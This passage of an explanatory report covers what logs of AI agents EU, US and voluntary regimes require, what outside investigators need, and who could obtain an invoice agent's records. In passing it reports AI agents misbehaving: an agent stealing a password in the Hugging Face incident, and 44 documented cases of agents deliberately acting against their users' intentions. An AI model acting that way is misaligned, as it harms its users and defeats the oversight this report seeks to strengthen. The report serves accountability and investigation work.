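The firm could make its agent a high-risk system by giving it new work, such as screening job applicants when the agent's maker intended it for bookkeeping. Under Article 25, the firm then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original maker must help with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The firm must also have a written agreement with its language model's supplier about the information and access the firm needs to comply.

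### What the Act leaves to standards

Article 12 sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching a face in camera footage against a database. The log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not mention tool calls, their arguments, approvals or the model's reasoning. Two providers could therefore keep very different logs and both claim to comply.

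The Act also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter how a system behaves, but this does not cover a firm that edits its own log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The practical point is sound, as the invented payment case shows. The log there contained the bookkeeper's "yes" but not what her screen showed. The legal argument is less certain, because Article 12 expressly requires a record of the people involved only for biometric systems.

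Two standards are supposed to fill in the details. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical basis, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. A provider that follows a European standard officially adopted for this purpose is presumed to comply with the law, but it may comply in another way.

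Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was out for comment and carried a notice not to refer to it as a European Standard. It has sections on choosing which events to log, storing them and protecting the log. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the German version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a project. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If that date holds, providers will have less than six months to apply the standard before the first duties start.

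VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises a draft of the international standard, under which systems would log routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions. The entries would include error codes, failed operations, retries and escalations to a person, with times and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. The draft offers a sample data structure but does not require one, so auditors might still have to adapt their programs to each provider's logs.

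The emphasis on errors would help an engineer more than someone investigating the invented payment. The bank confirmed the €1,840 transfer, so the software detected no error. An investigator would need the log to record routine activity, including this payment, in enough detail to show where the account number came from.

### The position in the United States

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties give the state a description of an incident, which is much less detailed than the agent's trace. They also do not require small firms to log what their own agents do.

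Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but an audit requirement does not by itself require developers to keep traces. A yearly auditor can examine a particular run only if the developer has kept that run's records, and a check of written safety procedures may not involve traces at all.

As written in 2025, California bill SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Such rules could make audit reports more trustworthy, but neither bill specifies what an agent's log must contain.

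The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance, has come closest to addressing agent traces. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, control what they are authorised to do and log their actions. The centre was seeking comments on a possible project, so the paper does not require anyone to keep or disclose anything.

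### Voluntary commitments

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed voluntary guidance. It sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and describes itself as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including auditability, which means that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after a run.

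Under this principle, the agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The deployer should monitor the log and protect it from tampering. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep their records consistent. Users should also be able to inspect what an agent did for them. In the invented firm, the bookkeeper could read a list of the day's payments each evening without having to approve every small one.

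Bengio and colleagues write that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 supports the claim about automatic trails, but it has no provision on tamper-evidence and requires only a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The common baseline they describe goes well beyond Article 12 and is better read as a proposal than as an account of present law.

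AI companies have also made voluntary commitments. ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess its work from inside the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. How much these evaluators can find out will depend on which logs they may search and whether they can publish without the company's consent. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement, perhaps just when the evaluators have found something embarrassing.

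On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An external auditor could help, but might confirm that a company has controls without reading any agent logs.

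### What an outside investigator needs

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a list of the access that independent investigators would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. The right-hand column adds the main objections a company could raise.

| Access | What it allows | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Reconstructing what the agents did and how their reasoning changed | Transcripts can contain users' data, passwords and working attacks |
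| Running the models involved | Testing whether the behaviour recurs, and whether the agent would do something worse | Outsiders could misuse or leak a dangerous model |
| Interviews with staff | Learning what people knew and why they acted as they did | Staff may reveal trade secrets or expose the company to lawsuits |
| Searches of training data with a language model | Finding how often similar behaviour occurred in training | The data may be personal or commercially valuable |

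METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take months, but suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

The list is long because METR wants to explain why an agent misbehaved as well as what it did. Transcripts may be enough to show that an agent stole a password, but an investigator has to examine the training to find out whether it rewarded similar thefts. Someone also has to run the model again to judge whether a proposed fix works. METR and Redwood had access to neither the main model nor the training in their own investigation.

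The need extends beyond one company. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed models and non-public information to the report.

The objections are serious, but most justify controlling access rather than refusing it. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what a company should retain and give investigators on request. An agent's reasoning and browsing history could then stay out of public databases but remain available to someone with a good reason to read them. Investigators can also work on the company's own computers, so that sensitive files stay with the company.

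Redaction is harder to get right. In the invented payment case, the account number ending in 4471 is confidential, but it also links the email to the payment. Deleting it from both records would remove that evidence. The firm can instead replace it with the same keyed hash in both records, so the investigator can still see that the numbers match.

Any detailed log raises security concerns, even if no outsider reads it. Google's guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, warns that logs become targets because they contain tool parameters and user inputs. Giving an investigator a copy creates another target. The draft ISO/IEC standard, as VDE describes it, would therefore allow third parties access only if they have permission and can store the logs securely and delete them afterwards.

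### Inspection by invitation and by compulsion

A company that invites investigators can give them wide access quickly, without a legal dispute over each file. But it can also choose whom to invite, which questions they may answer and what they may publish. The terms of the August 2026 investigation, for example, opened up more than a thousand transcripts but excluded OpenAI's safeguards.

Under the amended AI Act, a national authority can make a reasoned request for a high-risk system's logs, and the provider must give access to those it controls. The authority can also obtain the system documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task. It can see source code only if this is necessary to assess compliance and the other evidence has proved insufficient.

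A new Article 75a gives further powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI. The Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would normally include a model company's own agent. It can:

- order access to a system and explanations of it
- order the company to retain data and documents
- inspect premises, with a national court's authorisation where national law requires it
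- appoint outside experts and auditors.

Companies can be fined for misleading answers, but they do not have to reply if the Office sends a simple request instead of a formal decision.

These powers would cover much of METR's list. Access to the system could let appointed experts run it, and the rules on training data go beyond what most companies would offer voluntarily. Staff interviews are less clearly covered, because Article 75a mentions explanations from the company but no right to question particular employees.

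The Office can open a formal investigation only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. If a national authority asks it to look into a case, it has up to four months to say whether it will. The company may delete transcripts in the meantime, and a later order to retain data cannot recover them. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market. This exclusion could matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. However, the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

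A legal power to demand records also does not guarantee that they are complete. A regulator would have to test them for gaps, as METR and Redwood did, and may need outside experts to do it well. Unlike METR, the regulator could then order the company to produce any missing records.

### Who could obtain the invoice agent's logs

Suppose the invented firm is in the EU and runs its own harness, but gets its language model from an American company. Because of the forged email, €1,840 has gone to the wrong account, and the paper supplier wants to see what happened. The table shows who could obtain the main records, though the details depend on national law and the contracts.

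| Record | Holder | A regulator | A customer | A court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and approvals | The firm | A data protection authority, if it needs them for an inquiry | The supplier, if the firm agrees | From the firm |
| The model's inputs and outputs | The firm, if its harness stores them, and the model company for a limited time | The same authority, more easily from the firm | The firm, as the model company's customer, if its contract allows | From the firm, or with more difficulty from the model company |
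| The model's full reasoning | Usually only the model company | Difficult without a specific legal power | Often only a summary | From the model company, which would probably claim a trade secret |
| Payment records | The bank and the firm | Tax or financial authorities, within their powers | The firm, as the bank's customer | From either |

No regulator could demand these logs under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, because paying suppliers is not a listed use. EU data protection law may apply, since the emails contain people's names and perhaps their bank details. That law lets a data protection authority require the information it needs for its work, but the authority would check how the firm handled personal data, not whether the agent followed the approval rule.

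The same law gives individuals the right to a copy of their own personal data. If the window cleaner trades under his own name, he could ask for the entries about his invoices. The paper supplier is a company, so it has no such right. It can ask the firm for the log, and might offer to settle the dispute more quickly in return, but the firm may refuse.

The supplier could then sue for the unpaid invoice. It would hardly need the agent's log, because the bank statement shows that the money went elsewhere. The log would matter more if the firm tried to recover its loss from the model company or the maker of the lookup tool. American courts allow wide exchanges of documents before a trial, while German courts usually order a party to produce only specific documents. In either system, the firm could hand over its own records more easily than it could obtain those of a model company in another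 country.

A court cannot order anyone to produce logs that no longer exist, and the model company may have deleted its copies long before a case reaches a judge.

However, if the firm used the agent to screen job applicants after 2 December 2027, it would have to keep the logs for at least six months and give the national authority access on request. If the authority needed information about the language model that it could not obtain itself, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever the Office considered relevant. The firm would have to tell applicants that it was using the system, but the Act's logging articles would not entitle a rejected applicant to see the logs.
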